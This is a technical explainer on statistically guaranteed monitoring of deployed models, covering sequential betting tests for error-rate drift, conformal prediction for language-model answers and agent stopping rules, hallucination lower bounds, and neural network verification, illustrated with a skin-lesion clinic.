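The size of the bet determines which problems the test can find. The table compares the doubling bet with a smaller one, which gains 40% on each error and loses 2.1% on each correct answer. The table's figures do not account for the overshoot past 20.

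| True error rate | Doubling bet | Smaller bet |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Wealth tends to shrink | About 800 cases |
| 10% | 145 cases | 207 cases |
| 20% | 31 cases | 60 cases |

The doubling bet is the best fixed bet if the true error rate is 10%, and the smaller bet is best if it is 7%. Nobody knows the new error rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues compute each bet from the average and spread of the errors so far. The false alarm guarantee holds for any rule that sets bets from past errors, because the rule affects only how fast the wealth grows.

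The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the error rate is low. To get evidence that it is, the engineer can reverse the bet so that correct answers increase the wealth. If the true rate is 2%, the best reversed bet takes about 250 cases to show that the rate is below 5%. This conclusion applies to future patients only if the population stays the same.

### Any change, or only harmful change

The oldest tests of this kind look for any departure from exchangeability. A conformal test martingale tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets against exchangeability using the conformal p-values of new cases, which measure how unusual each case is compared with earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A gambler who suspects that the cases are getting stranger can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − *p* each time, so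 a p-value of 0.1 raises it by 40% and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%. The test requires no diagnoses if the score uses only the images.

Many changes are harmless, and some help. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of people in a survey of medical spending to make prediction easier. Coverage stayed at or above its 90% target, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. Their version weights the p-values for covariate shift, so it adapted to the new mix and raised no alarm.

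WATCH runs this weighted test alongside one that checks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the mix of inputs has probably changed too much for weighting to correct. If only the weighted test does, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed. This diagnosis is useful but not guaranteed, because the weighted test assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right, and bad weights can also trigger it. The theory in early versions of the paper also omitted a condition that makes successive p-values independent, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds for ordinary covariate shift, so their experimental results remain valid.

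Another approach is to test the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore changes that barely affect performance. Their test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since release exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. The clinic's original upper bound was 6.3%, so with a tolerance of two percentage points, the lower bound must exceed 8.3%. This also allows for the possibility that the classifier's error rate was slightly above 5% from the start, in which case a test against a fixed 5% limit would eventually raise an alarm.

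The average error rate since release reacts slowly to a change after a long period with few errors. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 10,000 labelled cases, the running average passes 8.3% only after another 4,900. Timans and colleagues therefore test whether the error rate at any given time exceeds the limit. On satellite images of changing land use, their test reacted faster than the other methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms. Tracking the running average without allowing for chance gave earlier alarms, but too many were false.

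| Monitor | What an alarm suggests | Labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal martingale on inputs | The inputs have changed | None | Reacts to harmless changes |
| Weighted martingale (Prinster and colleagues) | The relation has changed, or the weights are wrong | Yes | Depends on estimated weights |
| Average error (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Errors since release exceed the limit | Yes | Slow after a long good period |
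| Current error (Timans and colleagues) | The error rate has exceeded the limit at some point | Yes | May react to a brief problem |

Prinster and colleagues compared detection speed on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and answers changed. With a 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, their test needed 116, 190 and 173 cases on average, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537, 603 and 803. Much of that advantage disappeared under a weaker guarantee, which only requires an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues' test then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's needed 111, 154 and 193. If the clinic will reset the monitor every few months anyway, the choice between the two tests may matter less than it does under the 1% limit.

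### Changes that come late

Most systems work well for a long time before something goes wrong, and a gambler loses money during that time. After 10,000 cases at a 5% error rate, the doubling bet typically leaves a tiny fraction of the original wealth. If the error rate then rises to 10%, the alarm takes about 8,200 cases instead of 145, because the gambler must first win back the losses.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each keeps its share in cash until its turn comes. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The share for starting time *s* is

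$$\frac{1}{\log_2(s+1)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(s+2)}$$

which shrinks only slightly faster than 1/*s*. For the clinic, the gambler who starts after 10,000 cases has about one millionth of the original wealth. With the doubling bet, that gambler needs about 820 cases to raise the alarm, a tenth of the delay for someone who has been betting all along.

Liu and colleagues proved that the expected delay in detecting a change grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period before it. They also proved that no test with a lifelong limit on false alarms can avoid this growth, even if it knows exactly what the data look like before and after the change. Tests that guarantee only a minimum average time to a false alarm avoid it, but they will eventually raise a false alarm.

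The researchers monitored inputs without labels, using a classifier's uncertainty about each image as the score. They ranked each new score against a fixed reference set, because a growing set soon fills with changed images and makes them look normal. After 8,000 clean images, they introduced blur, noise and other corruptions. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay before detection was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. The test can find only changes that affect the chosen score.

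### Few labels, late labels and no labels

Ten confirmed diagnoses a day are expensive, while photographs without diagnoses cost nothing extra. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. A second model supplies provisional labels for the unlabelled cases, and the few true labels correct its bias:

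$$\text{estimated error} = \tilde R_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\hat R_{\text{labelled}} - \tilde R_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

A classifier's error rate can be estimated from mostly unlabelled data by using a second model's predictions as provisional labels, then correcting the result with a small set of true labels. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 9% of 1,500 unlabelled photographs. On 100 labelled photographs, it disagrees with the second model on 6% and with the true diagnosis on 8%. The provisional labels understate the error rate on the labelled photographs by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9% + (8% − 6%) = 11%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, so the false alarm guarantee does not depend on that model. A more accurate second model reduces the estimate's random variation, which allows an earlier alarm.

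The combined method gave a modest gain in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with the clinic's 5%. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and true labels alone did so at about step 800. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone did so at about step 530. With stronger labelling models, the combined method raised its alarm at about step 450.

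Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no new labels in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, flag cases with high predicted error, and raise an alarm if flags become too common. The guarantee assumes that, on average over time, wrongly flagged cases are no more common than in the calibration data. Under that assumption, any increase in flags must come from cases whose actual error is high.

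To test the idea, they removed parts of the training data from four datasets and gradually brought similar cases back after release. The error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they still flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. After the change, usually less than 25% of the flags were wrong, though in some runs 40% were. The assumption is plausible if the classifier is known to do badly on certain kinds of patients and those patients become more common. It fails if a new camera makes every photograph look difficult while the diagnoses stay correct.

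A simpler shortcut estimates accuracy from the classifier's own confidence scores. Solozobov (2026) explains in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that this is circular, because the scores must be calibrated, and a change in the relation between inputs and answers usually spoils calibration. Solozobov also tested several substitutes for labels on about 590,000 card transactions. The substitutes detected every simulated change in the inputs, but missed the changes that altered which transactions were fraudulent and left the inputs looking the same. No method can detect such a change without labels.

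When labels arrive late, checks that rely on them miss a change at first, even if every label eventually arrives. If the clinic waits three weeks for each biopsy result, it sees about 5,800 patients after a change before the first of their results comes back. Label-free monitors are most useful during this wait, when they can give an early warning that can later be checked against the labels.

### When the monitor's own assumption fails

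A monitor also relies on assumptions, which can fail while the system it watches works normally. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 steps of a time series and issue a new forecast at every step. The monitor checks each forecast against 96 values, and consecutive forecasts share 95 of them, so their errors are almost the same. In a simulation with no change, a conformal martingale with a 5% false alarm limit should have raised an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast had separate values, but in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped. Checking only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the forecaster stayed fixed.

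On real data such as electricity use and road traffic, the martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs. It also raised alarms on the errors of a fixed model, so the overlap and the model's updates were not the only causes. Real time series are rarely exchangeable even without them.

The skin clinic could make the same kind of mistake by entering several photographs of one lesion. If a patient has five photographs and the classifier gets all five wrong, the doubling bet multiplies the wealth by 2⁵ = 32, and a single patient can set off the alarm. Entering one photograph per patient avoids this.

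Han and colleagues also found the opposite problem. Some of their models kept learning after release and quickly adapted to a lasting change, so it no longer showed in the errors that the monitor tracked. Within 960 steps of a large change, a monitor on the original, unchanged model raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while the same monitor on the learning model's errors raised none. A clinic that updates its classifier should therefore keep the old version running in the background and monitor both versions.

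### After an alarm

The clinic first has to protect its patients while it finds out what happened. The safest fallback is to refer everyone, but that means 274 patients a day, and four dermatologists can see about 60. If the errors come only from phone photographs, the clinic can stop the automatic answers for those and continue with the rest. Before release, the clinic needs to have staff for the fallback and someone with the authority to order it.

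Automatic responses to alarms can make forecasts worse. One of the systems that Han and colleagues tested reacted to an alarm by resetting part of what the model had learned. Forecast errors then grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, compared with only one without the reset.

The next step is to collect new labels from a random sample of current patients. The cases that triggered the alarm are a poor substitute. They tend to exaggerate the new error rate, since the alarm's timing depended partly on a chance cluster of errors, and some may date from before the change. If the clinic confirms 50 diagnoses a day, it will have a new calibration set of 1,000 after 20 days. In the meantime, 29 cases are enough for prediction sets with 90% coverage at 95% confidence, though the sets will probably be large.

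Recalibration restores the guarantee but not the classifier's accuracy. The kidney models ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance. With such a ranking, even the smallest valid sets would list both answers for more than half of the patients, so those models need retraining or better inputs. At the skin clinic, a modest rise in set size or referrals after recalibration may be acceptable.

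Finally, the engineer restarts the monitor with a wealth of 1. Each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total at 5% over the life of the system, the engineer can set the alarm at 40 for the first period, 80 after the first restart, 160 after the second and so on. The chances of a false alarm in these periods are then 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which add up to 5%. Each time the limit doubles, the doubling bet needs only about 34 more labelled cases to reach it at an error rate of 10%.

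## Language models and agents

Suppose the clinic also wants a language model to draft answers to patients' written questions. Split conformal prediction has to score every possible answer. The image classifier has only five possible answers, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different answers of 20 tokens each.

Text is also harder to label. A photograph has one confirmed diagnosis, but "What is a dermatofibroma?" has many acceptable answers, and a good answer can still contain one false sentence, so someone has to judge each answer. A doctor can judge a few hundred, but for thousands, researchers usually rely on a program or a second language model, which also makes mistakes. Any guarantee about the text therefore applies only to the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong.

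### Sampling until a set of answers suffices

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, sample answers instead of listing them all:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if the model gave it too low a probability, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. Otherwise draw again.

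If each draw independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven draws would all fail about 8% of the time, so seven would be enough for a 10% limit. In practice the chance is unknown and differs between questions, so Quach and colleagues choose the three thresholds with Learn then Test. The share of new questions whose set contains no acceptable answer then stays below the chosen limit, with a stated confidence.

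They tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of draws. The user still has to find the acceptable answer in the set. A generated X-ray report counted as acceptable if an automatic labeller extracted the same 14 findings from it as from the radiologist's report.

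No threshold helps if all 20 draws are wrong. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the calibration data to estimate how often this happens. Suppose the clinic's model gets all 20 answers wrong on 150 of 999 calibration questions. The lowest achievable miss rate is then about 150/1,000, or 15%, so the clinic can't promise 90% coverage. In tests with five models on six datasets, including medical and financial questions, coverage typically fell short when the target miss rate was below this minimum, and was close to the target or better when the target miss rate was above it. Drawing more answers lowered the minimum, but each extra draw helped less.

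The floor is calculated across all questions, so it doesn't identify the patient who got 20 wrong answers. It is also only an estimate. With 150 failures in 999 questions, the 95% upper bound on the true floor is about 17%, so the clinic should not rely on a target of 16%.

A single threshold also treats easy and hard questions alike. In their work on conditional factuality, Ye and colleagues learn a threshold that varies with features of the prompt, such as topic or difficulty, and accept more sampled answers when the prompt is hard. In a simulation with 50 samples per prompt and 10,000 calibration prompts, a single threshold missed too often on hard prompts and too rarely on easy ones. Their method's miss rate stayed close to the 10% target in all ten difficulty groups. They report similar results, with smaller answer sets than other methods, on reasoning questions, general questions and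 image captions.

They also offer a version with a guarantee for the specific calibration set in use. This guarantee is still an average over prompts, so it doesn't ensure 90% coverage for hard prompts.

### Removing doubtful claims

A patient would rather get one reliable answer than a set of twenty. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) make an answer more reliable by making it less specific. Their program splits the answer into claims, scores each one, removes those with low scores and merges the rest. One way they score a claim is to ask the model the same question several more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim.

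Suppose the clinic's model answers the question about dermatofibromas with five claims, and the engineer samples ten further answers.

| Claim | Further answers that contain it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A dermatofibroma is a harmless growth | 10 | Yes |
| It usually appears on the legs | 9 | Yes |
| It feels firm | 8 | Yes |
| It disappears within a few weeks | 6 | No |
| A doctor should check it if it changes | 5 | Yes |

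To set the threshold, doctors check every claim in 99 other answers. Each answer's score is the highest support count among its false claims, or zero if it has none. For an 80% target, the threshold is the 80th smallest of the 99 scores. If that is 7, the program keeps only claims with a count above 7. The patient reads that a dermatofibroma is a harmless, firm growth that usually appears on the legs.

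The proof is the same as for split conformal prediction. If the questions are exchangeable, there is at least an 80% chance that the new answer's score is no higher than the 80th smallest calibration score. In that case, every false claim has a count at or below the threshold, so the program removes it.

The 80% refers to the share of answers with no false claims, not the share of claims that are true. Higher targets quickly remove more of the answer. If the 90th smallest score is 9, a 90% target leaves only the claim that the growth is harmless. If the 95th smallest is 10, a 95% target removes every claim, and the empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee.

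It also does not account for omissions. In the example, even at the 80% target, the filter removes the advice to see a doctor if the growth changes. All the remaining claims are true, but they might falsely reassure a patient whose growth is changing. The clinic could add such warnings to every answer, outside the filter.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4. It raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions from web searches, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. They labelled 50 answers from each dataset themselves, after finding many errors in earlier researchers' crowd-sourced labels. In repeated random splits of these answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully correct answers typically varied by about 9 percentage points. A clinic that calibrates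 on so few answers could easily get 71% instead of 80%.

Later results with smaller models and longer answers look much worse. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) asked models about eight topics, such as cities, books and inventions, and collected 300 answers per topic. They set one threshold for all topics, with a target of 80% of filtered answers being free of false claims. For Gemma 3 12B, 88% of the filtered answers about movies were free of false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks were.

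The adaptive version first predicts from the prompt how strict the filter needs to be, then divides the claim scores by this prediction and calibrates a single threshold on fresh data. A poor prediction doesn't affect the average guarantee. Although this version never used the topic labels, its results across the topics ranged from 78% to 81% for Gemma and from 79% to 82% for Mistral 7B.

Both versions removed 81% to 82% of the correct claims. The original answers had roughly 25 claims each, and the adaptive version kept an average of 3.7 for Mistral and 4.8 for Gemma. Long answers need such strict filters because an answer counts as correct only if every claim in it is true. If each of 25 claims independently had a 99% chance of being true, only 78% of answers would be entirely true. The score also ranked claims poorly, so the program had to remove many true ones to catch the false ones.

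### Answering or abstaining

The system can also leave the answer unchanged and decide only whether to show it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) describes a system that samples several answers to the same question, has the model judge which of them agree, and abstains if too few do. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the expected rate of hallucination, meaning false answers shown to the user, stays below a chosen limit.

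This rate is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the limit is 5% and the system answers 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of its answers can be wrong. A patient who receives an answer would probably care more about the error rate among answered questions, called the selective risk.

Dong and Shinnou bound that rate instead. They measure uncertainty by sampling ten answers, grouping them by meaning and computing how widely the answers spread over the groups. The table shows, for the exact binomial bound, how many trivia questions four of their seven models answered under two error limits.

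| Model | Error rate without abstention | Answered, 10% limit | Answered, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 57% | Almost never certified |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62% |

In 34 of 100 random splits, Qwen2.5-3B had no threshold that met the 5% limit, and Vicuna-7B had none in 99. Llama answered more questions than the larger Qwen model at the 5% limit despite making more errors overall, which suggests its uncertainty score was better at separating its wrong answers from its correct ones.

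The "provable alignment" in their title means only that an answer matches a reference answer, and does not concern the model's goals or values. The experiments included no correction for trying many thresholds, so a properly certified system would answer somewhat fewer questions than the table shows.

Agreement between sampled answers is misleading when the model repeats the same mistake. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, illustrate this with a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine of ten answers and Canberra in one. The ordinary uncertainty score is 0.55, just below the cut-off of 0.58, so the system would answer "Sydney". Their method raises the score when the groups of answers look fragile, in this case to 0.62, and the system abstains. But if all ten answers fell into a single "Sydney" group,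 the score would be zero. Their formula leaves a zero score unchanged, so the system would still give the wrong answer.

Developers can also train a model to recognise questions it can't solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a model decides before answering whether to try a question or hand it to a stronger model. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B made the correct decision 87.8% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 79.0% after training on explanations from a stronger model. This training comes with no guarantee, but an engineer could add one by counting the model's errors on the questions it keeps and computing a binomial bound on the error rate.

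### Passing doubtful judgements to stronger models

Language models increasingly judge other models' answers, and these judges can also abstain. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) starts with a cheap judge that compares two answers. The judge repeats the comparison while imitating different human annotators, and the agreement among the repeats serves as its confidence. If the confidence is below a calibrated threshold, a stronger model takes over. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

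Suppose the clinic uses such a cascade to check 1,000 drafted answers. A small model decides 600, a large one decides 250 of the rest, and a doctor reads the remaining 150. If at most 10% of each model's decisions differ from a doctor's, at most 85 of the 850 differ in total. The engineer needs 97.5% confidence in each limit for both to hold together with 95% confidence. The engineer also has to calibrate the large model on answers that the small model passed on, because those are harder than average.

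On a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, the cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement with people while deciding almost 80% of the cases. GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement on the same data. The guarantee covers agreement with human annotators, who can be wrong. For medical text, the clinic would have to calibrate against the judgments of doctors who check the facts rather than readers' preferences.

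### What the theorems on hallucination prove

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model trained to imitate text will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model that imitates the text faithfully must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. Since it cannot know their birthdays, almost all of these statements will be false.

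Apart from small terms, their result is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{f_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once among *n* statements. Miscalibration here means the difference between how often the model produces statements of various kinds and how often they occur in real text. The theorem applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, but not to arithmetic, where a model can work out answers it has never seen.

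*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to prompted answers and other kinds of error. The paper turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from small terms, a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements. So if valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, a model that imitates text will produce errors.

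A model can avoid these lower bounds by abstaining. If it answers "I don't know" to every question about an unfamiliar birthday, it no longer imitates the training text, so it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense and the lower bound can fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know", which never hallucinates but isn't much use outside the database.

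They also explain why further training often fails to teach abstention. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Chow's rule gives the same cut-off for these scores.

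### When the judge is wrong or the conditions change

A conformal filter limits only the errors that its automatic judge finds, so someone has to measure the errors that the judge misses. Suppose a filter ensures that the judge would reject less than 10% of the filtered answers. Doctors then read 300 random filtered answers and find 6 that contain a false claim but that the judge accepted. The 95% upper bound on the share of such answers is about 3.9%, so up to about 14% of all filtered answers may contain a false claim.

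Published checks are often much smaller. Rubashevskii and colleagues labelled the claims with GPT-4o and compared only 40 of its labels with human judgements. Even if all 40 had matched, the upper bound on the error rate would have been about 7%. Most of the actual disagreements were over true claims that GPT-4o had labelled false, which makes the filter stricter than necessary.

Automatic comparison with a reference answer can also be too lenient. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough. By this rule, Vicuna-7B got only 17% of the trivia questions wrong, compared with 41% on a multiple-choice test with unambiguous answers. The trivia questions may have been easier, but a lenient rule would produce the same gap.

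The mix of prompts also matters, because it can change after calibration. Judging by Gemma's results with one threshold for all topics, the promised 80% would fall to 65% if users asked only about artworks. An adaptive threshold reduces this risk for topics in the calibration data, but it can't be expected to work for topics missing from the data.

Coverage can fall even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets for four open models that answered multiple-choice questions on their own. Coverage was 90.0% in that setting but fell to 73.9% when the models also saw peers unanimously give a wrong answer, which lowered the probability they gave the right one. Weighting the calibration questions can't fix this, because the mix of questions hasn't changed. Engineers whose agents read one another's answers therefore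 need to calibrate them with those answers visible, and the guarantee will still depend on how often the peers are wrong.

Replacing the model has a similar effect. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) replaced a question-answering model with a weaker one. With a target miss rate of 10%, the new model's prediction sets missed 16.4% of correct answers when the threshold came from the old model's scores, and 9.9% after recalibration.

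### Steps that depend on one another

Claim filtering works best when the claims do not depend on each other. Suppose an answer contains three claims: a patient weighs 70 kg, the dose is 2 mg per kg, and the patient therefore needs 140 mg. If the filter removes the dose per kilogram, the reader can no longer check the total. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual, so a correct conclusion without its supporting steps does not count as a success.

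Agents make the dependence stronger, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Suppose the clinic's agent reads referral letters, updates records and books appointments, and a typical run takes 50 steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 60% of runs are free of errors. If the errors may be dependent, the clinic can guarantee only that at least 50% of runs are free of errors.

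To promise that 90% of runs will be free of errors based on the error rate of single steps, the engineer would need to show that this rate is at most 0.2%. By the rule of three, this takes about 1,500 steps without an error, or 30 whole runs. But the binomial formula assumes independent draws, and steps from the same run are not independent. The engineer should therefore count whole runs, just as Brodeur and colleagues counted patients instead of voxels. If the runs are independent draws from the tasks the clinic will see, 29 runs without an error are enough to make the same promise with 95% confidence.

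The engineer can also use conformal prediction to decide when the agent should stop and ask for help. Suppose the agent computes a doubt score before every action. The engineer records 199 runs in a test system where mistakes have no real consequences, without letting the agent stop, and staff mark the first action in each run, if any, that would be harmful in real use. Each run's result is the highest doubt score up to and including the marked action, or infinity if no action was marked. The threshold is the tenth smallest of the 199 results, and in real use the agent stops before any action whose doubt score reaches it.

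If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded runs, the chance that the agent takes a harmful action before stopping is at most 10/200, or 5%. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the ranking argument compares whole runs. The recorded runs remain valid evidence because the threshold doesn't affect what the agent does until it stops. If fewer than ten of the 199 recorded runs contain a harmful action, the threshold is infinite and the agent never needs to stop.

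This guarantee covers a run only up to the first stop, because once a staff member corrects the agent, the run continues from a situation that the recorded runs may not contain. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, cover later steps by having a person choose the right action whenever the prediction set contains more than one option. They calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action in it. Their robot chooses from a short list of possible actions at each step, which makes it possible to label the right one.

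An agent that writes its own commands has no such list, so the clinic would again need a judge to decide which actions are harmful. It would also need new test runs after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. With many changes, some calibrations will be wrong by chance. Dubey and Huo therefore give each new calibration a share of one overall error budget, which keeps the risk of false alarms below a fixed limit through any number of upgrades. Their theorem covers systems that choose from a finite list of answers and excludes open-ended text.

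## Formal proofs that cover a whole range of inputs

Small changes to many pixels of a photograph, chosen to mislead the classifier, can turn a confident "melanoma" into a confident "benign mole" while a doctor sees no difference. Testing on a sample of ordinary patients does not reveal the effect of such tampering, but a formal proof can cover every such change up to a stated size.

The software that looks for these proofs is called a neural network verifier. It takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output. It then returns a proof that the property holds everywhere in the region, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit. For a photograph *x* that the clinic's classifier labels as a mole, the property could be

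$$f_{\text{mole}}(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every other diagnosis } j \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ at each pixel } i$$

where *f* stands for the raw numbers that the network computes before softmax.

### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify on paper. Suppose it takes two measurements of a lesion, border irregularity $x_1$ and colour variation $x_2$, and has two hidden neurons that replace negative results with zero:

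$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

A positive *y* means "suspicious". One lesion measures 2 on both scales, which gives *y* = 3.5. If each measurement may be off by up to 1, is *y* positive for every possible pair of true values?

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. Both inputs lie between 1 and 3.
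2. Their sum lies between 2 and 6, and so does $h_1$.
3. Their difference lies between −2 and 2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2.
4. The output lies between 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 6 − 0 − 0.5 = 5.5.

The range includes negative values, so the proof fails, even though *y* never falls below 1.5. The lower bound combines the smallest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 1$, with the largest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 3$. No lesion can have both values, but computing separate ranges for $h_1$ and $h_2$ ignores that both depend on the same measurement. In a deep network, the gap between the computed range and the true range builds up from layer to layer.

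Branching, which here means splitting the range of $x_1$ at 2, reduces it. If $x_1$ is between 1 and 2, $h_1$ is at least 2 and $h_2$ at most 1, so *y* is at least 0.5. If $x_1$ is between 2 and 3, $h_1$ is at least 3 and $h_2$ at most 2, so *y* is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover the whole region, which completes the proof.

Better bounds can avoid the split. For inputs between −2 and 2, the graph of $h_2$ lies below the straight line that joins its end points, so $h_2 \le (x_1-x_2+2)/2$. Substituting this into the output gives

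$$y \ge (x_1+x_2) - \frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2} - 0.5 = 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 - 1.5 \ge 0.5$$

Keeping the formula in terms of the inputs preserves the link between the neurons. Zonotopes also preserve this link, but in a different way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre plus limited movement in several directions.

The verifier can also branch on whether the neuron $h_2$ is active. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and *y* is $x_1+x_2-0.5$. Otherwise *y* is $2x_2-0.5$. In both cases *y* is at least 1.5, which is its exact minimum.

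| Method | Lower bound on *y* | Proof succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | No |
| Intervals, with $x_1$ split in two | 0.5 | Yes |
| Linear bounds, no split | 0.5 | Yes |
| Linear bounds, split on $h_2$ | 1.5 | Yes |

Each neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce about 10³⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by no longer splitting a case once its bound is good enough, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with the number of these neurons.

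### Certifying a confident answer

The same bounds can show that small changes to an image won't alter the classifier's decision to answer without a doctor. Suppose a verifier shows that, for any change of up to 1% in each pixel, the raw number for "mole" stays above 4.5 and those for the other four classes stay below 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The softmax score for "mole" is then at least 89%. With a threshold of 85%, the classifier will call this lesion a mole for every image in the region, without a referral.

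The proof covers changes to each image, but the engineer still needs labelled cases from a variety of patients to find out how often certified answers are right. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six networks trained to be easy to verify. One of them labelled 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0% as both correct and stable when each pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. If the clinic got 660 certified correct answers on 1,000 random test photographs, the binomial formula would give a 95% lower bound of about 63% on the share of future patients who would get the right diagnosis however the pixels changed within that limit.

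Certifying larger changes lowers accuracy. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding network was right on only 57.2% of unaltered photographs and certifiably right on 35.5%. The proofs are also slow. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ended without an answer after 1,000 seconds.

### Prediction sets under tampering

Split conformal prediction loses its guarantee if someone alters the new photograph but not the calibration photographs, because the cases are no longer exchangeable. In 2022, Gendler and colleagues proposed scoring many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and averaging the scores. After a suitable transformation, the averaged score changes by at most δ/σ when the image is altered by a total length of δ, where σ is the size of the noise, so they raise the threshold by that amount. The method works with any network, but computing the true average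 would take infinitely many noisy copies. Yan and colleagues later pointed out that the guarantee has to allow for the error from using a finite number, and added a margin for it.

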